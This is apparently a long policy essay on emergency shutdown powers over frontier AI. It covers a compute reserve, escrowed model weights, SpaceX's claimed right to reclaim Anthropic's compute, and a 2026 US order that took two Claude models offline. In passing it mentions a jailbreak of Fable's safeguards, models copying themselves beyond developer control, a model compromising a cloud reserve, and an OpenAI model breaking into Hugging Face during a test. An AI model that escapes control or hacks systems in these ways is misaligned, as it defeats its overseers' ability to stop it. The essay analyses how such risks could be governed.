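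### What extra compute could do in an AI emergency

Extra compute would help most with testing. Suppose investigators learn that a widely used model behaves dangerously in conditions that its safety tests did not cover. They would want to repeat the tests with many variations, and because each test runs separately, more machines would finish the job sooner. If there were 100,000 tests and each used eight GPUs for an hour, 10,000 GPUs would take about 3.3 days and 1,000 would take about 33 days. But extra machines wouldn't help if all the tests miss the danger, or if people have to read the results one by one.

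Retraining a safer model takes far more compute. If each GPU and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, a reserve of 10,000 GPUs draws 15 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025. With similar chips, OpenAI's whole fleet could do 60 days of the reserve's work in about half a day. A reserve of this size is therefore better suited to adjusting an existing model than to building a replacement. A large developer that wants to repair its own model already has enough machines, so the reserve is most useful when the developer won't divert them or when outsiders need to check the repair.

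Outsiders who tried to retrain a model would also need the developer's data, its code and probably some of its engineers. Even then, the new model might have the same flaw as the old one if nobody had found the cause.

Compute could also run AI systems that find and fix weaknesses in other software. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed Operation Patchlight, a three-year effort that would give security tools and free compute to the people who defend critical infrastructure. The AI can write a fix quickly, but the software's owners still have to check and install it, which may take longer.

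The need for this kind of work often comes with some warning. In August 2026 IFP estimated that the United States had around four months before Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. Governments can plan and budget for a threat that is four months away. A reserve would matter more if thieves stole such a model and released it overnight.

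Compute would be less useful against a biological attack. IFP argues that defences against disease depend heavily on factories and other physical infrastructure, whereas a lack of knowledge is more of a constraint on attackers. Researchers could use a reserve to look for a treatment, but someone would still have to manufacture it. Compute also cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it to machines around the world.

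### Who could use the reserve, and when

To limit moral hazard, the holder should let outside evaluators and defenders call on the reserve, and admit the developer's engineers only to help them. It should approve these users in advance, because investigators trying to contain a rogue model could not wait for a review panel. The COVID-19 consortium reviewed more than 180 research proposals during the pandemic, which suited a crisis that lasted for years. The National Science and Technology Council still concluded from the consortium's experience that agreements negotiated beforehand were critical.

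Under the council's plan, a program office would draft the conditions for opening and closing the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve its activation. For AI, Schelling's advice to tie penalties to visible acts suggests triggers such as a developer's report of a serious incident to a regulator, or the failure of an automatic shutdown like OpenAI's in September 2026. No list will cover every emergency, so the council's plan would also let the office ask the federal body to open the reserve for an unforeseen event.

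The holder could reduce the cost of false alarms by releasing the machines in stages. A listed event might automatically release 1,000 GPUs for three days, which would cost $180,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A committee could decide during those three days whether to release the other 9,000. Investigators would start immediately, and the committee would have less reason to delay for fear of wasting money.

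### Getting hold of the model

Investigators also need the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. A developer can keep the weights and let outsiders test the model over the internet, but it can then cut off their access at any time, and they can't retrain the model or examine its internal workings. A developer with sole custody of the weights can therefore block much of the work the reserve is meant to support.

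The developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each new model at the reserve, together with the software needed to run it. An independent agent would keep the key and release it only when the trigger occurred. The developer would have to update the deposit regularly, and the holder would have to check that the copy worked, since an old or broken one would be useless.

Every additional copy of a model's weights is also another target for thieves. IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on standards for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Until a reserve can meet such standards, a developer has a good reason to refuse to deposit its weights. The COVID-19 consortium offers little guidance on security because it supported only open, publishable research.

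The reserve also has to keep working during the emergency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer manufacturer that commented on the American plan, warned that a crisis might disrupt the reserve's own machines. This is a particular danger with AI, because a model that had broken into a cloud company could spy on a reserve housed there, or disable it. The holder should therefore keep the reserve's machines and passwords separate from those of the developers it may have to investigate.

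### Staff and drills

An emergency reserve needs people who can run an unfamiliar model on unfamiliar machines at short notice. Members of the COVID-19 consortium found that just getting researchers working on the computers they had been lent took substantial time and effort. The council estimated that a program office would cost 2 million dollars a year, and a software platform linking the different machines another 2 million. Specialists in the most capable AI models would probably cost more, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the price of the chips.

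The council wanted at least one exercise a year, to test the software and let the people who run the machines meet those who would use them. The 2024 exercise was only a discussion, but it exposed some problems. Beforehand, the organisers asked the 20 invited participants what resources their agencies had and what legal powers they would need to share them, but received only six completed questionnaires. Cohen and Patel concluded that a lack of legal authority would be a major obstacle, and that agencies should obtain that authority before a crisis.

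A better drill would take the machines away from their normal users without notice, load a deposited model and run a set of tests with known answers. Using all 10,000 GPUs for a day would cost $600,000. The holder could publish how many machines it received, how long it took to get them, and whether the model worked. Publishing these results regularly would let the public estimate how likely the reserve is to work.

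### The cost of keeping compute ready

The holder could keep machines idle, let others use them if they agree to give them up when asked, or pay a cloud company for the right to displace its customers. Keeping ten thousand GPUs idle at $2.50 an hour each would cost $219 million a year. If the holder rented them out at half price to users who agreed to give them up in an emergency, the net cost would fall to about $110 million. A right to displace customers might cost a tenth of the full rental price, or $21.9 million, plus the normal rate whenever the holder used the machines.

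| Arrangement | Yearly cost with no emergency | Added cost of a 60-day emergency | Total for a year with one emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | $219 million | None | $219 million |
| Machines rented at half price to users who must leave | $109.5 million | $18 million in lost rent | $127.5 million |
| Right to displace a cloud company's customers | $21.9 million | $36 million | $57.9 million |

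All these figures are proportional to the hourly price, and the 10 percent fee is an assumption. At that fee, the right to displace customers is cheaper than idle machines unless the holder uses the compute for more than 328 days a year. Idle machines also become outdated, so after a few years the holder would have to pay for newer ones or accept a weaker reserve.

But the right to displace customers may fail just when the holder needs it. In a serious AI emergency, demand for compute would probably jump, as developers rushed to retest their models and banks, hospitals and governments rushed to scan their software for weaknesses. Suppose these customers offered the cloud company 10 dollars an hour. Over 60 days, it would earn 108 million dollars more by serving them than by honouring its contract with the reserve, which is almost five years of fees. Since it would have already collected this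 year's fee, it would have an incentive to break its promise, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Raub's condition requires the contract to set a penalty of more than 108 million dollars for failing to deliver. A cloud company that accepted such a penalty would want a higher fee, and might claim that a technical fault had prevented delivery. The contract would therefore have to count any failure to deliver as a breach, whatever the cause. Hewlett Packard Enterprise similarly argued that providers in the American plan should not be able to opt out when the reserve needed what they had pledged.

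A cloud company might also sell the same capacity several times over. Suppose it sells five clients the right to the same 10,000 GPUs, and each client has a 5 percent chance of calling on them in a given year. If the clients' emergencies are unrelated, the chance that two or more call in the same year is only about 2 percent, so overselling looks fairly safe. But if a single AI crisis would cause all five to call, the chance of a conflict is 5 percent, and four of the five get nothing. The company could go many years without a conflict and appear reliable. To prevent overselling, the contract could name specific machines and let an auditor confirm that nobody else has an emergency claim on them.

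Existing agreements about spare capacity may not help in a shortage. Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell, as AIwire (2025) reported. This protects CoreWeave when demand is weak, but if every machine were rented during a crisis, there would be no unsold capacity for Nvidia to buy.

A mixture would avoid some of these problems. A holder could keep 1,000 GPUs in reserve for the first days of an emergency and pay for the right to use 9,000 more, for about 42 million dollars a year. Investigators could then begin the most urgent tests even if the cloud company were late in providing the other GPUs.

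### Redirecting a developer's own compute

IFP has proposed a way to find much more compute without anyone setting it aside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. They feared AI systems would soon do most of the work of improving AI and that progress would become too fast to control. In a report the following month, IFP suggested what pacing could mean in practice.

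Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, would write guidelines with advice from developers and outside experts. The guidelines would specify which kinds of automated research were too risky, and at what threshold. If a developer crossed the threshold, the government and the company would consider moving compute and staff from that research to making models safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI more widely through new products and services.

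This has two advantages over a separate reserve. First, frontier developers have far more compute than any outside holder could probably afford. Moving 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would free about 95 megawatts, roughly six times the power of the 10,000-GPU reserve. Second, moving compute would take it away from the dangerous work, whereas with a separate reserve the developer could continue that work at full speed while outsiders used the reserve.

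The proposal also costs the developer less, since the compute can be sold to customers, and this makes a developer more likely to accept it. But unlike a reserve with a fixed purpose, it would let a company satisfy the guidelines by selling more of its existing products, without adding anything to safety research or emergency defences.

The larger difference is that the developer keeps custody of its machines. Crossing the threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving them. IFP sees the main benefit as having a plan ready, and does not ask developers or the government to commit in advance to following the guidelines. A developer that endorsed the proposal would therefore not yet have made a credible commitment.

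IFP is cautious because it does not think current levels of automation justify such a shift, worries about creating a regulator that others could misuse, and wants to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage. These are good reasons not to move compute today, but weaker reasons to leave the later decision so open, since the developer may then face one of Raub's golden opportunities.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had moved the compute. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, research and serving customers, but it opposes a law requiring this. Methods for checking from outside, such as inferring a data centre's workload from its power use, are still immature, and IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until these methods improve, the government could place its own experts inside the companies, as IFP also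 recommends. If those experts could see the compute budgets and publish the totals, a developer would find it much harder to announce a shift and then not make it.

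## SpaceX's claimed right to take back Anthropic's compute

When an AI developer rents compute, an outside party already has custody of the machines. In May 2026 SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, claimed that it could, for safety reasons, take back the compute it rented to Anthropic.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which had acquired his AI company, xAI, in February, owned the data centre. Musk had built it to train xAI's model, Grok, but Grok never had enough users to fill it. Anthropic had too little computing capacity for its users. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had been growing 80-fold a year, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

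Musk explained the deal in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but that it could "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI took "actions that harm humanity". If SpaceX has this right, a private company holds some shutdown capacity over a frontier developer without any law behind it.

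### What the companies have put on record

Musk's post is the only public evidence for the right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, pointed out that the condition was missing from the press release and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it. NDTV nevertheless reported that the contract "allegedly" includes a "Humanity Clause", which makes a social media post sound like a contract term that someone had read.

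Both companies later described the lease to investors when they sold shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in SpaceX's May prospectus, which gives a fee, an end date and a notice period but no condition about harm. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the terms changed after that.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly fee | How either side can leave |
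|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its prospectus | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not stated | 90 days' notice after a 180-day lease |
| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, in its own prospectus | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

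Reuters noted that SpaceX had not mentioned a six-month lease in its filing. The two accounts are probably compatible, because three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about six months.

SpaceX has not published the contracts, which would show whether the right exists. On 29 May the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not depend on them, since either side could end them on 90 days' notice and it could "easily" find other customers for the machines.

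The notice period is not a safety measure either. SpaceX's contract with Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, also lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short commitment to Anthropic because it might need the compute back. By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had agreed to a longer one. SpaceX could have left by early November 2026 under the June terms, but it must now wait until about April 2027 to leave the first agreement and about June 2027 to leave the second.

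### Who decides, and on what grounds

SpaceX does best on custody, one of the five questions to ask about any outside holder. It runs the buildings, so it can turn the machines off without help from Anthropic's engineers. But Anthropic could sue for damages if the contract does not allow this.

Musk would probably decide whether to take back the compute. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk, its chief executive and chairman, would control the election of its board. He could decide quickly on his own, but nobody inside the company is well placed to overrule him.

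Musk has not defined the trigger. In February he accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts. He could easily have described this alleged hatred as harming humanity. In May, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he said he was impressed, but Anthropic cannot know whether he will still think so next year.

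On a broad reading, the condition may already be met. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many of those violations may have been harmless, but with so many, SpaceX could probably find a harmful one whenever it wanted a reason to act. On a narrow reading, SpaceX would have to wait for a catastrophe. Following Schelling's advice to tie penalties to visible acts would avoid both problems. For example, the trigger could be a model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control.

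Ninety days' notice is also far too slow for an emergency. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. In early December 2026, SpaceX could not yet give notice. To help in an emergency, it would need a separate right to act immediately, and Musk's post did not mention timing.

### What SpaceX would gain or lose

SpaceX would lose a lot of money by taking back Anthropic's compute, which gives it a strong reason to overlook warning signs. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5 billion dollars. SpaceX now makes more than half its money renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

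How much SpaceX lost would depend on how quickly it found a new tenant. At the full fee, each empty month would cost it 3.1 billion dollars. If compute were so scarce that someone would pay more than Anthropic does, SpaceX would soon make more from the new tenant than it had lost. Scarcity would therefore make SpaceX more willing to take back the compute, whether the danger was real or a pretext.

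SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, though it may not want Colossus 1 for itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that slow connections and mismatched chips made the site hard to use alongside SpaceX's other data centres. Training needs thousands of chips to work in sync, so mixing chip generations slows it down. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using the site for inference, which does not have this problem.

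The conflict of interest is sharper at Colossus 2, a newer data centre where Anthropic has also rented capacity and SpaceX was training its next Grok model. Taking back that capacity would slow a rival and could speed up SpaceX's own work. SpaceX seems to prefer the rent for now, though that could change if Grok improved. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing The New York Times, reports that Musk told staff revenue per GPU mattered more than scores on performance tests, and that SpaceX has cut back some of its own AI projects.

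### A safety power as a bargaining tool

A supplier that can take back a customer's compute can also use that power to demand a higher price. In June, Musk wrote that the lease might end, or that SpaceX might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic between 3 and 5 billion dollars. Anthropic was then due to pay SpaceX 15 billion dollars a year, so if it could have found replacement machines at the same price, SpaceX could have demanded 20 to 33 percent more for a year before moving became cheaper.

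The 90-day notice period already gives SpaceX some of this leverage, but a right to reclaim compute over harm could give it much more. Anthropic can use the notice period to move its work gradually. If SpaceX could act at once, Anthropic would not have that time, and SpaceX could use the threat even during the months when neither side can give notice. Musk has promised a "reasonable off-ramp", but this is another promise that only the party making it would enforce.

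Anthropic has leverage too, as SpaceX's largest customer. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would not extend the lease beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Reportedly, neither side had given notice.

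Even if Anthropic did accept a harm clause, that would be weak evidence of how safe it expects its models to be. It was so short of compute in May that even a careless developer in its position would probably have signed.

### A model that also runs elsewhere

Losing the SpaceX sites would not stop Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware, and it rents from several other cloud companies. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

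Losing SpaceX's compute would still hurt Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments. It did not name the supplier, but the amount nearly matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Because short-term compute costs considerably more, SpaceX probably supplied well under half of Anthropic's computing power.

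SpaceX can impose a heavy penalty on Anthropic by taking back compute, but it cannot make sure that a particular model stops, because Anthropic would choose what to run on the machines it had left. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could keep Claude available by cutting research. It could also turn customers away to keep a dangerous experiment running.

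Stopping a model would require every supplier with a copy to act. Suppose a model runs with four suppliers, and each has an 80 percent chance of cutting it off in time. If they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is only 41 percent. The careless developer in the earlier example accepts an outside shutdown power once the chance of its use falls below half.

Anthropic's other suppliers may be more reluctant than SpaceX to take back its compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic as well as compete with it, so they would damage their own holdings by shutting it down. Infobae reports that their contracts mostly rule out cancellation unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. No single supplier can order the others to act with it, though a government could.

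### Why a cloud company might still be a good holder

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules by protecting models from theft, recording who uses how much compute, verifying what customers report, and in some cases cutting off customers who break the rules. Other industries already do similar work. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding for specified violations, and banks must keep records and help block illicit payments.

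Providers already collect much of the necessary information, because they need it to bill customers and run their machines. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use it to distinguish training from inference and to measure how much compute a job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

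SpaceX is therefore badly placed to judge whether Claude harms humanity, but it could check a promise to pause. If Anthropic said it had stopped all large training runs, SpaceX could probably see whether one was still running in Memphis. It would not see a run at Google or Amazon, so an auditor would need records from every supplier. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers may try to disguise their workloads or move to countries with weaker oversight.

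A supplier can also act under a contract without waiting for a new law, and it has a reputation to protect. SpaceX wants to compete with established cloud companies, whose customers, Moore said, care about what happens when something goes wrong. If SpaceX took back Anthropic's compute on a thin pretext, other customers would worry about losing theirs. Gene Munster, an investor, was less reassured. He gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and saw Musk's habit of changing his mind as the main risk.

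Concern for its reputation does more to stop a supplier from taking back compute without justification than to make it act when it should. Customers would quickly hear if SpaceX took back compute unjustifiably, but they might never learn that it had ignored a warning.

Heim and colleagues want governments to write the rules and cloud companies to carry them out, whereas SpaceX would write its own rule, judge whether Anthropic had broken it and impose the penalty. Even without a new law, a contract could separate these roles by listing events that SpaceX can observe, letting SpaceX suspend service immediately for three days, and leaving any longer suspension to an independent arbitrator.

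Three days' rent at the full fee is about $310 million. Anthropic could pay that sum to the arbitrator, who would pass it to SpaceX if the suspension was justified and otherwise return it to Anthropic. SpaceX would then lose the rent only if its accusation was false. A rival might accept losing $310 million to disrupt Anthropic, so the arbitrator should be able to award further damages.

The contract should also forbid SpaceX from using the suspended machines for Grok or renting them to someone else. This follows Williamson's advice that a hostage should be of little use to whoever holds it. SpaceX could instead lend the machines to the investigators, who would still need access to the model. Colossus 1 alone has about 22 times as many GPUs as the 10,000-GPU emergency reserve costed earlier.

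## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers, including on every cloud service that offered them. A few hours earlier, the US Department of Commerce had ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using the models. The department used its power over a frontier developer, whereas SpaceX has only claimed a right to take back compute.

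Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against helping hackers, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Trusted organisations |
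| 12 June | The department required a licence for any foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of organisations | No customers | Listed companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the licence requirement | No customers until the next day | Listed companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public | Trusted organisations |

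### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries.

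Cutting off everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to obey the order. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

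The government may have intended to block Fable for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. One official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, a reason that has little to do with users' nationality.

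The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter avoids the public consultation a new rule would normally require. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

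The order had a weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. People who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it. Another company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Because Anthropic obeyed, the episode did not settle whether the department could have forced a developer that refused to comply.

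### Two accounts of the flaw

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to keep quiet, but it also sells rival models. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes analysts who suspected that Amazon did not mind seeing Anthropic have a setback.

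David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious because it could let people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the flaw. All these concerns could be genuine,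 but they call for different remedies, because Anthropic could patch a flaw in Fable's safeguards without removing a spy's existing access to Mythos.

Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

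The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* is more sympathetic to the government. It points out that Anthropic itself considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, so an easy way around Fable's safeguards could create a serious national security risk. That is a good reason to investigate any report of a bypass quickly, but it justifies a shutdown only if the flaw exposed the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, and Anthropic says it did not.

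The department's experts may have agreed with Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the original and fixed versions of Fable's safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and the government may know things it has not disclosed, but the public evidence suggests the flaw was minor.

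### The terms of release

Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos for listed organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity.

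Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also committed, in its own announcement, to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It did not say how much compute it would provide, or whether the government would have custody of it. The offer is also a weak signal in Spence's sense, because even a careless developer would probably offer compute to get its best product back on sale.

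Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition makes Anthropic's market access something like a hostage for its commitments. The first undermines this, because Anthropic could lose that access even if it kept every commitment. According to Spencer Fane, nobody has published the specific terms of the commitments, and the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

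### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost Fable for 18 days. Many had no clear remedy, because contracts typically offer credits for a short outage and a right to terminate after a long one, and 18 days fell in between. Some customers were using the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the models away hurt these defenders as well as attackers.

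The order gave investors a new risk to consider as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value to about 627 billion dollars after the order, then raised it towards 720 billion once the government lifted the controls. It judged that between a quarter and a half of the damage to its pessimistic scenarios remained, because the government could impose the controls again. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that similar actions could recur and seriously harm its reputation, whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

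The order may also have slowed Anthropic's research. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post whose author says their confidence is low, cites an outside estimate that Mythos made research at Anthropic 1.55 times as fast. If all of Anthropic's researchers lost Mythos for the two weeks until 26 June, they would have lost about five days of progress at their pace with Mythos. The true loss is probably smaller, because they could still use older models.

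### Speed without custody

The models went offline within hours, much faster than SpaceX could act with 90 days' notice. But the government couldn't switch them off itself. Anthropic's engineers disabled them because the company chose to obey. It had strong reasons to, since it was American, was about to sell shares, and expected to get the models back. A developer close to a decisive lead might instead go to court or hide what it was doing.

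The order also restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. A developer could obey a similar order and still let its American staff continue a dangerous experiment. A rule about foreign customers would probably not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Export controls were a makeshift tool for this purpose, and the department had not published what would trigger such an order. A bipartisan group of four members of Congress asked Lutnick what standards he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). If Sacks is right, Anthropic got an informal warning, but it had no hearing to challenge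 the evidence. Kessler said the order did not need the formal sign-off from other departments that an export licence requires (S&P Global, 2026).

Skipping these steps saved time, which would matter in a real emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to confirm that there was an emergency. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that provides a fair and transparent process for using it.

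### Whether using the power makes the next threat believable

Before June, developers had good reason to doubt that this administration would use such a power, because it had opposed AI regulation and rescinded an earlier export rule covering model weights. After the order, Kessler could tell Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models with the government before release.

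OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the threat worked. Two weeks after the order, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the new policy applied to the whole industry, not just Anthropic. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, but it might have agreed anyway, since an executive order of 2 June had already called for voluntary testing before release.

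The quick reversal, however, may lead developers to expect the government to act readily but settle within weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the government struggled to keep the restriction in place while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. An 18-day interruption is expensive, but as in the signalling example, the penalty may be too small to deter a careless company that hopes to dominate the industry.

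Unpredictable use may also weaken developers' reason to invest in care, though only slightly if arbitrary shutdowns are equally likely to hit everyone. In the signalling example, the careless developer has a 20 percent risk of a justified shutdown and the careful one has a 5 percent risk. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the government shuts down each developer without good reason, their total risks rise to 28 percent and 14.5 percent. Care still cuts the risk roughly in half.

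The result changes if being careful attracts attention. A careful developer might publish more about what its models can do, or refuse more military requests, and so face a 25 percent chance of an unjustified shutdown. Its total risk would then be almost 29 percent, slightly higher than the careless developer's.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was in this position. According to the forum post, the company invited scrutiny by warning loudly about Mythos's hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists "disproportionate regulatory action" as a possible result of its views on safety, though companies tend to list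 every conceivable risk in such documents. But Sacks denied that the earlier disputes played any part, and the government also restricted GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's main rival.

Anthropic's care before launch may also have helped it recover. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, and it took less than three weeks to produce a fix that satisfied the government. A developer without such a team might have stayed offline longer.

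Developers could plan better if they knew what the government required. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what safety standards would satisfy it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says officials reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August but declined to make it public.

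## Proposed laws for government shutdown powers

No American AI law lets the government halt a system that is already running, so the Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to get Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026. Other countries have not gone much further. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but does not specify who may order a suspension or what evidence they need.

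Lawmakers in Washington and California have proposed creating a government power specifically for AI shutdowns. As of 5 December 2026, none of their proposals had become law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

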